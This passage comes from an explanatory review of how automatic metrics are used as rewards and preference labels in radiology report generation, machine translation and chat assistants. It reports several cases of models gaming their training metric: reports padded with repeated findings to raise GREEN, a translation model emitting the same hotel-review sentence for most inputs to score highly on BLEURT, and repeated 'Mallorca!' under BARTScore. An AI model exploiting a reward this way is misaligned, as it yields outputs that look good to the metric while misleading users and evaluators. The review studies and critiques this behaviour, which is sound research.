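The reports with the preferred GREEN scores were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 56.3 words compared with 52.7. But when Hein and colleagues trained CheXagent with DPO on these pairs and chose the settings with the highest GREEN score, the model's average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2. Radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words. Most of the added text repeated earlier statements, sometimes word for word.

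The formula suggests why repeating findings could raise the score. A report with three matched findings and two errors scores 0.6. If it repeats two of the matched findings and the language model counts them again, the score rises to 5/7, or 0.71, although the reader learns nothing new. Normal findings such as "no pneumothorax" also count as matches and are easy to repeat.

Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled score:

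$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{candidate length} / \text{reference length},\; 1)}$$

A report 30% longer than the radiologist's loses almost a quarter of its score, whether the extra words are repetition or a correct detail the radiologist left out. To save computing time, the researchers used this score only to choose training settings and left the preference pairs unchanged. The average length under DPO fell to 68.7 words. They varied only one DPO setting, $\beta$, which controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the same labels produced reports of 140 words at one value and 69 at another.

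The length gap between preferred and rejected reports was a poor predictor of how much training would lengthen a model's reports. For CheXagent-2, the preferred reports were 19% longer than the rejected ones, a much wider gap than for CheXagent. Yet training only lengthened its reports from 46.8 words to 60.9, even with settings chosen by plain GREEN. Its reports were shorter than the radiologists' before training, so some of the extra length may have been useful.

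Using a clinical metric as the reward can also make reports too short. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained another model, RadVLM, with four rewards. One was RadGraph F1, which compares the body parts and observations that a program extracts from the generated and reference reports. It led to very short reports and improved only its own score. Using either BERTScore or RadCliQ as the reward improved all seven scores they measured. RadCliQ combines wording and clinical scores and is designed to match radiologists' error counts.

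### Which labels led to more accurate findings

On their own metrics, each set of labels did best, as in the traffic experiments. Hein and colleagues therefore used a third measure, CheXbert. This program reads a report and marks which of 14 categories apply, among them pneumonia, fractures, medical devices and "no finding". Comparing its marks for the candidate and the reference gives an F1 score for each category:

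$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of findings in both reports, $FP$ the number only in the candidate and $FN$ the number only in the reference. The table shows the results of DPO with settings chosen by the length-controlled score. The CheXbert average combines four F1 scores, two over all 14 categories (the last two columns) and two over five of them.

| Model and labels | GREEN | BERTScore | CheXbert average | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
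|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, starting model | 0.249 | 0.856 | 47.9 | 38.9 | 50.9 |
| GREEN labels | 0.325 | 0.862 | 51.4 | 41.5 | 54.1 |
| BERTScore labels | 0.285 | 0.869 | 53.7 | 42.5 | 56.1 |
| CheXagent-2, starting model | 0.326 | 0.888 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| GREEN labels | 0.387 | 0.891 | 56.4 | 45.8 | 59.7 |
| BERTScore labels | 0.352 | 0.896 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 59.7 |

For CheXagent, labels based on wording (BERTScore) led to more accurate findings than labels based on clinical errors (GREEN) with all five training methods. Hein and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that training over-optimized GREEN more than BERTScore.

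The pairs suggest a simpler reason, which is that BERTScore separated accurate reports from inaccurate ones at least as well as GREEN did. With BERTScore, the preferred reports had a macro F1 of 0.582 and the rejected ones 0.395. With GREEN, the figures were 0.574 and 0.411. Four reports from the same model share a style, so much of the difference in their wording probably comes from the findings. CheXbert also ignores location and severity, so the F1 scores don't reflect GREEN's ability to catch a report that puts fluid on the wrong side.

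With CheXagent-2, the two averages diverge. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores of the separate findings, so every finding counts equally. Micro F1 adds up the hits and errors for all findings first and computes one score from the totals, so common findings dominate. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with fluid around the lungs and 10 with a fracture:

| | Fluid | Fracture | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
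|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 found, 30 missed, 30 false alarms (0.70) | 5 found, 5 missed, 5 false alarms (0.50) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Model 2 | 74 found, 26 missed, 26 false alarms (0.74) | 1 found, 9 missed, 1 false alarm (0.17) | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Model 2 misses nine of the ten fractures but still has the higher micro F1. CheXagent-2 shows a milder version of this. Both sets of labels raised its micro F1 to 59.7, but BERTScore labels lowered its macro F1 while GREEN labels raised it. The losses with BERTScore labels must therefore be mainly in findings that appear in few reports.

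Hein and colleagues resampled the test set 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Compared with the starting model, only the gains in micro F1 over the 14 categories were statistically significant. But the 90% intervals for the macro F1 of the two trained models, 44.5 to 47.1 and 41.7 to 44.4, do not overlap. So the evidence that the two sets of labels led to different models is stronger than the evidence that either set changed macro F1 from its starting value. The intervals do not account for random variation between training runs, since each model comes from a single run.

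### What happened to pneumonia

The appendix of *CheXalign* lists F1 for each finding. These are some of the scores for CheXagent-2:

| Finding | Starting model | GREEN labels | BERTScore labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.672 | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.543 | 0.545 | 0.478 |
| Fracture | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.271 |
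| Pneumonia | 0.284 | 0.325 | 0.066 |
| Lung lesion | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.166 |
| Filled air spaces (consolidation) | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.127 |

Training on BERTScore labels slightly improved the model's reporting of findings it already reported well, but almost eliminated its ability to report pneumonia correctly. Pneumonia accounts for about two thirds of the macro F1 gap between this model and the one trained on GREEN labels. With pneumonia excluded, the starting model and the model trained on BERTScore labels both have a macro F1 of about 45.9, and the model trained on GREEN labels has 46.9.

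DPO with BERTScore labels also lowered CheXagent's F1 score for pneumonia, from 0.227 to 0.141, even as the overall averages rose. With GREEN labels, DPO gave a score of 0.231. But another training method, ORPO, also gave 0.231 with BERTScore labels, so the labels can't be the only cause of the drop.

One possible reason is that pneumonia is an interpretation of the X-ray. The image shows a cloudy area, and the radiologist judges whether an infection might explain it. In a published example, CheXagent-2 trained on GREEN labels described such an area and added "although infection is not excluded". The version trained on BERTScore labels mentioned only the cloudy area. A cautious remark can lower BERTScore's precision by adding words that the reference doesn't contain, while GREEN can treat it as an insignificant difference and ignore it. A single example can't establish this explanation, and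 nobody has tested whether such remarks became rarer across the dataset.

Performance on fractures got worse with both sets of labels, and somewhat more with GREEN. An emergency department looking for pneumonia would notice which labels a developer had used, but a hospital that mainly follows patients with fluid around their lungs might not.

A radiologist also marked the correct and incorrect statements in 18 reports, six for each of three patients. This small check favoured GREEN labels, unlike the CheXbert results for CheXagent. For one patient, who had just had a procedure to widen the oesophagus, the radiologist's original report described the lungs as well expanded. CheXagent-2 trained on BERTScore labels reported a mild partial collapse. The version trained on GREEN labels did not make this error, but it stated twice that there was no pneumothorax. Hein and colleagues say that a complete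 evaluation would need larger studies with radiologists.

### Leaving the weights to the user

Another approach is to train one model that can follow several metrics and let the user choose between them. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, give the model a list of weights along with the X-ray. For MIMIC-CXR, the weights apply to BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts single words, and to F1 on the CheXbert findings:

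$$R = p_1 \cdot \text{BLEU-1} + p_2 \cdot F_1, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = 1$$

During training, the program draws new weights at random and uses reinforcement learning to raise the resulting reward. Afterwards, a user can change the weights without retraining the model.

| Weight on wording | Weight on findings | BLEU-1 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.416 | 0.363 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
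| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.407 | 0.393 | 0.363 | 0.329 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.405 | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.335 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.392 | 0.436 | 0.376 | 0.353 |

Half of the clinical benefit, measured by F1, comes from removing the last 20% of the weight on wording. The paper's text gives the rise in F1 as 0.363 to 0.436, but its table shows that these figures are precision.

The weights also change which findings the model reports. For one X-ray, the radiologist noted mild congestion in the lungs and a mildly enlarged heart. The model mentioned both when all the weight was on findings, but neither when all the weight was on wording. The report that left them out still shared many words with the radiologist's, most of them describing what the patient did not have.

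The paper presents the weights as a way to serve radiologists who prioritize either fluency or accuracy. But BLEU-1 ignores word order, so it hardly measures fluency, and the experiments did not measure radiologists' preferences. The comparison with earlier models also takes the wording scores from one end of the table above and the clinical scores from the other, although no single setting achieves both.

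Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, extend the idea to preference pairs. They build three sets of 10,000 pairs, labelled by RadCliQ, RadGraph F1 and GREEN, train a model on all three with adjustable weights, and use the improved model to make new pairs. Because their small starting model could not produce varied reports for the same X-ray, they group reports by disease, take the best-scoring ones as preferred, and pair each with a random report from the rest of its group. The rejected report therefore comes from another X-ray with similar findings, so the model can learn little from the pair about whether a disease is present.

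The table shows the scores after three rounds. A lower RadCliQ is better.

| All weight on | RadCliQ ↓ | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.77 | 0.227 | 0.289 | 0.476 |
| RadCliQ | 2.54 | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| RadGraph F1 | 2.65 | 0.273 | 0.324 | 0.516 |
| GREEN | 2.66 | 0.249 | 0.341 | 0.484 |
| All three equally | 2.61 | 0.254 | 0.327 | 0.504 |

Each metric improved most when the preference labels were based on it alone. Among the other metrics, RadGraph F1 labels raised CheXbert F1 the most, although using RadGraph F1 as a direct reward had made RadVLM's reports very short. GREEN labels raised CheXbert F1 the least, and Hein and colleagues had also found, using CheXagent, that GREEN labels raised it less than BERTScore labels did. The paper acknowledges that these metrics may not match what clinicians need.

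### Wording and accuracy in turn

The trade-off between wording and accuracy depends partly on when each reward is introduced. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares three schedules. Training on clinical F1 alone gave an F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Mixing in a BLEU reward from the start raised BLEU-4 to 0.081 but lowered F1 to 0.510. Training on F1 first and adding the BLEU reward later gave the best scores on both, with an F1 of 0.516 and a BLEU-4 of 0.097. The paper attributes the small drop in F1 under mixing to a conflict between style and accuracy, but the last schedule suggests that the two conflict very little if the model learns the findings first.

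Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, go further and use BLEU-4 as the only reward. They report an F1 of 0.506 on the clinical findings, 4.5% above the best earlier method. They chose BLEU-4 because it varied little and tended to move in the same direction as the clinical scores. But their pipeline also has other sources of clinical information. Before reinforcement learning, the model is given the diseases that a separate classifier detects in each training image. During reinforcement learning, the program regularly returns to the best version of the model so far, which it picks partly by RadGraph F1. Like Hein and colleagues' length-controlled score, RadGraph F1 affects which model is kept even though it is never part of the reward.

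*SDR* (2026) proposes a reward that treats the findings in a report as an unordered set. This suits chest X-rays better than a task with ordered steps, such as a robot washing a cup, because a report can mention the heart before or after the lungs. The method also assumes that the findings are independent, which is less certain. Consolidation is a common sign of pneumonia, so a model that misreads one cloudy area can get both findings wrong, and the reward may count one mistake twice.

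## Machine translation: models that please the metric that trained them

Human ratings are easier to collect for translations than for chest X-ray reports, because raters need to know two languages well but don't need to be radiologists. The organisers of WMT, an annual translation competition, have collected such ratings for years, and researchers have used ratings like these to train networks that score translations automatically. Developers now use these networks to filter training data, label preference pairs and choose the final output. They often use the same networks to evaluate the result, so a higher score may mean that the translation is better or only that the system has been optimised for the metric.

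### Overlap metrics and trained metrics

chrF works like BLEU but counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, so a word with a different ending still earns some credit. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are neural metrics. Each begins with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, and further training teaches it to predict human ratings of translations.

| Metric | Basis of the score | Needs a reference translation? |
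|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | Yes |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | Yes |
| BLEURT | Predicted human rating | Yes |
| COMET | Predicted human rating | Yes, and the source sentence |
| CometKiwi | Predicted human rating | No, only the source sentence |
| MetricX, xCOMET | Predicted human rating | Versions with and without |

Neural metrics agree with human ratings better than overlap metrics do. Neural metrics that need no reference also avoid penalising a good translation for differing from a poor reference, but their labels depend entirely on what the network learned from past ratings.

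### The same hotel review for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, examined what happens when a translation model trains directly on a metric. They first trained models to imitate human translations and then switched to minimum risk training. For each source sentence $x$ with reference $y^*$, the model generates 12 candidates $y$, and training lowers the expected loss

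$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, y^*)$$

The loss $\Delta$ is small when the metric's score is high, so high-scoring candidates become more likely.

Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score turned negative. The model had begun to write nearly the same German sentence whatever the source, praising a hotel's location and helpful staff. One version appeared 689 times among the translations of 3,003 test sentences, and another, differing only in one capital letter, appeared 386 times. The sentence scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the letter "a", on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

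Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations. They found many hotel reviews in the training data, which made these sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's training included artificial examples derived from translation data, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this made BLEURT score the same kind of text too highly. They found a similar flaw in BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore often just repeated "Mallorca!".

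A metric can therefore agree well with people on ordinary translations and still fail on text that no human rater has scored. Training can lead a model to produce such text, but doesn't always. For translation into English, training on BLEURT also raised COMET, and BLEURT peaked after 100 to 550 steps. For English to German, BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 steps. Training on COMET for English to German raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, without a collapse.

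Two changes prevented the collapse. One was to add the ordinary imitation loss, which rewards the model for each correct word. The other was to train on the average of BLEURT and either BERTScore or COMET, and both pairs eliminated the repeated sentences. Yan and colleagues caution that their method finds a flaw only if some other metric does not share it.

Preference data offers some protection against universal translations, because a program can only label outputs that a model has already produced. It cannot mark a sentence praising a hotel as preferred, for example, if no candidate contains one. The protection weakens when developers repeatedly train a model and sample new candidates from it, since an odd sentence that appears once and is preferred will appear more often in the next round.

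### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the wider problem metric interference. It means using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a model and to evaluate it. Normally, a metric $M$ scores a translation $h(x)$ that does not depend on $M$. Under interference, it scores $h(x; M')$, where $M'$ is $M$ itself or a metric with similar errors.

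Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect when it affects the model's weights, for example through preference labels. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort scores more. They tested it and one indirect form, the filtering of training data, but left preference training to future work.

For the direct form they sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and chose one by minimum Bayes risk decoding. This method treats the candidates as stand-in references for each other and picks the one with the highest average score:

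$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(y_i, y_j)$$

This method selects among the model's outputs without changing its weights. The human reference is used only for evaluation. The table shows the results for English-to-Chinese translation.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (likeliest next word each time) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
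| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 |

Choosing translations by a given metric always raised the score on that metric. Choosing by COMET lowered BLEURT slightly, and choosing by BLEURT lowered COMET. Between ordinary systems, a COMET gain of more than one point suggests that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider this estimate too high when COMET was also used to choose the translations.

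COMET and BLEURT conflicted in only one language direction. In the other three, choosing by either metric raised both scores. This is weak confirmation, since the two networks were trained on similar data and may make the same mistakes. Choosing by a neural metric lowered chrF in all four directions, but this is also hard to interpret, because a correct translation in different words shares fewer characters with the reference. Human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition are more informative. A version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all eleven language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human ratings.

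Filtering training data had milder effects. Pombal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 sentence pairs, chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or by the reference-free version of a metric. For English to Chinese, training on the pairs CometKiwi rated highest raised the CometKiwi score from 67.8 to 73.0, but also raised COMET from 76.8 to 79.3 and chrF from 24.4 to 26.6. Each metric's highest score went to the model trained on the data that metric had selected.

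Pombal and colleagues report similar conclusions for the other three directions, but their figures are less regular. In all three, data selected by CometKiwi gave the best xCOMET score, ahead of data selected by xCOMET itself. From German to English, filtering by MetricX gave a worse MetricX score than random selection. Selecting training data with a metric therefore does not guarantee a high score on that metric.

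### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust. They train a small statistical model on translations that no metric has selected, to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. They then replace the COMET scores of the system that used COMET for selection with the model's predictions. If COMET rates a translation much higher than the other metrics would suggest, the correction removes most of the excess.

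The researchers measured how well each score reproduced human comparisons between the affected system and its competitors, including how clear each difference was. The correction improved on plain COMET only slightly, from 0.8277 to 0.8278 over all competitors and from 0.6775 to 0.6846 among the strongest systems. The best of several variants, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from the translations of all the other systems, reached 0.8656 over all competitors. But the researchers compared the variants on the same test data, so this figure may be optimistic. The correction also cannot remove an error that all the metrics share.

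### What people thought of the chosen translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used human raters to evaluate selection at output time. They sampled 128 translations per passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

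Choosing translations by a single neural metric did not generally give better results than taking the most likely next word each time. In some cases the translations were significantly worse, as with MetricX from Chinese to English. Scores on other neural metrics still rose, so evaluating with a different one would not have revealed the problem. For example, choosing by MetricX raised the average score on a large version of xCOMET from 82.3 to 85.5 across 14 language directions.

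In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese text says the seller has not sent it yet but can send it in the afternoon. Both MetricX and xCOMET chose a fluent but inaccurate translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". Across most language pairs, choosing translations by a single metric made them less accurate, though fluency often improved for widely used languages.

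The averaging in minimum Bayes risk decoding may contribute to this. Suppose 12 of 20 candidates contain the same mistake, and the metric scores a pair of candidates 1 if they agree on the point and 0.5 if they don't. A wrong candidate then averages $(12 + 4)/20 = 0.8$ and a correct one $(8 + 6)/20 = 0.7$. A metric that ignores the source sentence cannot detect that the majority is wrong.

Selecting translations with many metrics together worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found that an ensemble of neural and overlap metrics gave significantly better translations than using no metric. In the seller example, CometKiwi and COMET gave the wrong translation a low score, which offset its high scores from MetricX and xCOMET.

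Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that people preferred them mainly because they were more fluent, and that choosing by metric helps less now that language models already write fluently. The raters judged Gemini's ordinary output better than the human reference translations in all six language pairs.

### Swapping the metric behind the labels

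Results from preference training are more favourable. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) started from ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. For about 2,000 sentences in each of ten language directions, they collected three candidates: ALMA's translation, GPT-4's and the human reference. Two large reference-free metrics, CometKiwi and xCOMET, scored all three. The candidate with the highest average score became the preferred translation and the one with the lowest became the rejected translation. The human reference was treated like the other two, so it could be the one rejected.

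Their training method, CPO, drops the starting model from the DPO loss and adds a term for imitating the preferred translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

To check for bias towards the labelling metric, Xu and colleagues repeated the training with labels from each metric alone.

| Labels | CometKiwi, into English | xCOMET, into English | CometKiwi, out of English | xCOMET, out of English |
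|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| CometKiwi | 82.59 | 88.82 | 85.87 | 93.97 |
| xCOMET | 82.33 | 89.17 | 85.43 | 94.09 |

They conclude that there is no significant bias. Scores on each metric rose slightly more with its own labels, but between 76% and 91% of the gain also appeared with the other metric's labels. Scores on BLEURT, which was not used for labelling, also improved. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese-to-English translations from the original and the trained model, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. They rated the trained model higher in 37.5% of cases and the original higher in 22.2%, with the rest tied.

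Xu and colleagues also argue that exploiting a metric must be difficult, since DPO on the same pairs slightly lowered the scores. This argument is less convincing because DPO could have failed to raise the scores for many reasons, so its failure is weak evidence of how another method raised them.

### When the human translation is a candidate

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, kept the same model and candidates but added labels from chrF. These are their CPO results for translation out of English:

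| Labels | xCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| xCOMET | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| xCOMET, human translation removed | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| chrF | 88.89 | 80.99 | 42.50 |
| chrF, human translation removed | 90.83 | 79.37 | 51.11 |

Training on preference pairs labeled with chrF lowered the model's chrF score by seven points. The human translation was both the reference and a candidate, so it matched itself perfectly and was preferred in every comparison. The model then learned to tell human text from machine text, much as Tian and Goel had warned in their work on traffic. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used xCOMET labels but made the human translation the preferred one in every pair, chrF fell even further, to 39.81. So the drop came mostly from including the human translation among the candidates, rather than from chrF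 as a measure of similarity.

With the human translation removed, the choice of metric still mattered for translation out of English. Labels from xCOMET improved all three scores, while labels from chrF raised chrF but lowered both neural metrics. The choice made little difference for translation into English, where chrF labels gave an xCOMET score of 89.26 and xCOMET labels gave 89.91, both well above the starting model's 87.80. These tests had only two candidates per sentence, ALMA's and GPT-4's, so the two metrics may often have produced the same label.

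Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tried using 50 candidates from ALMA alone, labelled by xCOMET. After they tuned the choice of pairs, this worked about as well as using GPT-4 and the human translation. The resulting model scored 92.87 on xCOMET when translating out of English, and its chrF of 49.11 was only slightly below the starting model's. Nobody rated these models' translations by hand. The rejected translations that worked best were moderately bad, scoring about 90% as high as ALMA's normal output, which fits the finding on chat models that the very worst candidate is a poor choice for the rejected answer.

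### How good the labels are

In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) compared metrics with professional linguists' ratings before building preference data. One linguist per language pair rated five good translations of each of 200 sentences. The best combination of metrics was the average of two xCOMET models. Its highest-scoring translation was also one of the linguist's top-rated translations 47.0% of the time from English to German and 48.7% of the time from Chinese to English.

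These figures should be compared with chance, because the linguists could give several translations the top rating. Based on the published counts, a random pick would succeed roughly 26% of the time for German and 40% for Chinese. The metric was clearly useful for German but added little for Chinese.

Labels from this combination still improved a 7-billion-parameter Tower model according to neural metrics. Whether overlap with the reference translation fell depended on the training loss. For translation from English, DPO alone raised COMET from 84.32 to 84.64 but lowered chrF from 52.25 to 49.90. With an added term for imitating the preferred translation, COMET reached 84.99 and chrF was 52.42. The human translation was not among the candidates here, so its presence cannot be the only reason overlap falls when neural scores rise.

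In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) directly compare BLEU and COMET labels. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate sentences both with and without the preceding text. The table gives the COMET scores.

| Labels | Sentence alone | With preceding text |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 87.11 | 87.15 |
| BLEU | 86.96 | 87.16 |
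| COMET, sentence by sentence | 87.97 | 88.03 |
| COMET, two versions averaged | 87.99 | 88.06 |

BLEU labels brought practically no improvement over imitation, while COMET labels added almost a point. But Li and colleagues also scored the results with COMET, so some of the difference may come from using the same metric for training and evaluation. The filter for pairs may also have favoured COMET. It keeps only pairs in which both translations score above 30 and their scores differ by 0.2 to 10 points. If Li and colleagues used the same limits for BLEU, they probably lost many more pairs, since changing a few words can move a sentence's BLEU score by more than 10 points.

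To test the default COMET labels, annotators scored both translations in 200 pairs without knowing the labels. They gave the translation labeled as preferred a higher score in 112 pairs and a lower one in 66, with 22 ties. Excluding ties, they agreed with the labels 63% of the time. The BLEU labels were not checked against human scores.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ greatly in how strongly they optimise the metric. The model that wrote about hotels trained for thousands of steps and could move towards any text that BLEURT scored highly. Kovacs and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of 128 candidates for every passage, which favours translations that the metric overrates. CPO training made a single pass over about 20,000 pairs, each drawn from three competent translations, and its loss also rewards imitation. Occasional wrong labels largely cancel out in this setting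 unless the metric makes the same mistake across many sentences.

The quality of the starting model probably matters too. ALMA's translations had room to improve, while raters already preferred Gemini's to the human references. A metric that can separate poor translations from good ones may be unable to detect small differences between good ones.

The swap between CometKiwi and xCOMET is also a narrow test, because the two metrics belong to the same family and use similar training data. It cannot detect a mistake that both make. Still, when Pombal and colleagues compared smaller versions of the two on translations of the same sentence, the scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.50, so it is informative that training on labels from one metric raised scores on the other. The larger change from xCOMET to chrF produced models that differed much more, at least when translating out of English.

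The studies suggest that preference training on neural labels improved ALMA's translations, at least from Chinese to English, where human raters confirmed the improvement. Automatic scores probably exaggerate such gains, and they are a poor guide to which neural metric gives the best labels. To find that out, people would have to rate translations from models trained on different labels for the same candidates, which none of these studies did.

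### When the source does not give a gender

Some differences between translations have little to do with quality. The English word "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but a German translator usually has to choose between "Arzt" and "Ärztin". *Watching the Watchers* (2024) tested reference-free metrics on sentences that leave the gender open. Most of the metrics scored masculine forms significantly higher in most language pairs. The bias increased with model size across three versions of CometKiwi and across three general language models used as judges.

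All the metrics except MetricX and the smallest language model also scored gender-neutral wording significantly below gendered wording, although the source text gave no reason to choose a gender. The gap was widest for English-to-Spanish translation.

Even a small bias of this kind could have a large effect on hard labels. If two candidates differ only in gender and the masculine one scores 0.001 higher, it wins every time unless the program drops near-ties. When candidates also differ in other ways, the bias decides only close comparisons, but always in favour of the masculine form. A metric that uses a reference translation would tend to favour whichever gender the human translator chose.

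It is still unclear whether the bias reaches the translations of models trained or selected with these metrics. Half of CPO's labelling score came from the version of CometKiwi with the strongest bias of the three, and the training data included translation from English into German, Czech, Icelandic and Russian, which all mark gender on many words. The human raters saw only translations from Chinese into English, where "doctor" is the same word for a man and a woman.

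## Chat assistants: when word overlap works and the reference matters more

In *BLEUBERI*, which first appeared in May 2025, Chang and colleagues found that word overlap works surprisingly well for judging chat assistants. Two good translations usually share many words because both must keep the meaning of the source, but two good answers to a request for dinner ideas may share almost none. The results are the strongest evidence that the choice of metric can matter little, although they also show that the choice of reference can matter a lot.

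### Predicting which answer people prefer

The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Chang and colleagues removed ties and had several language models answer each question to provide references. Dropping questions that any of these models refused to answer left 889 comparisons. For each one, a program picked the answer with the higher score.

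| Rule for picking the answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

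The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results. The second is more likely to be right, because it is reported with the other measured values. The authors revised the paper twice between May and October 2025, so the introduction may contain a number from an earlier draft. If 77.6% is right, BLEU was 3.4 points behind this reward model instead of 1.4. With 889 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU was close to the reward models but probably not equal to them.

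With a single reference by Claude, BERTScore and ROUGE-L agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. (ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.) Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, so their errors probably overlap only partly.

BLEU succeeded partly because many of the comparisons were easy. The conversations date from 2023, when chat models still differed a lot in basic competence, and removing ties left only pairs in which the user saw a difference. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score had a heading for each language and the correct figure of 6.1 billion, as did the reference. An answer that misses the question or gets the number wrong tends to score lower on any similarity metric.

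Mathematics was the main exception. In a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. If the reference ends with "x = 1/2", BLEU gives a candidate that ends with "the answer is 0.5" no credit for being right.

### The author of the reference

Changing the source of the reference shifted agreement by more than ten points, much more than changing the metric did. This is partly because some sources answer less accurately than others. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, is often wrong, and with its references BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer.

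The length of the references also matters. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, whereas Claude's were 1.6 times as long. The correlation between this difference in length and agreement with users was −0.78 across the reference authors. Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched word sequences that they obscure the useful ones.

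BLEU's penalty for short candidates probably adds to the problem. When the reference is 4.5 times as long as the candidate, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.030. For a candidate 20% longer, the factor is 0.064, more than twice as high. When the reference is only 1.6 times as long, the same extra length raises the factor only from 0.55 to 0.72. With a very long reference, BLEU therefore comes close to ranking answers by length.

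References also reflect their authors' decisions about what to answer. Suppose a reference author declines a question about medication with a stock apology. A candidate that declines in similar words shares most of its text with the reference, while one that gives careful dosage advice shares almost none, so BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore would all score the refusal higher. Comparing the metrics with each other wouldn't reveal the problem, because it comes from the reference they share. The 889 comparisons can't show this effect, since they exclude questions that a reference author refused.

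### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores a group of outputs for each input. They trained three models on 5,000 prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with answers. People wrote 45% of the answers in the pool they drew from, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives averages over four instruction-following tests, judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

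| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
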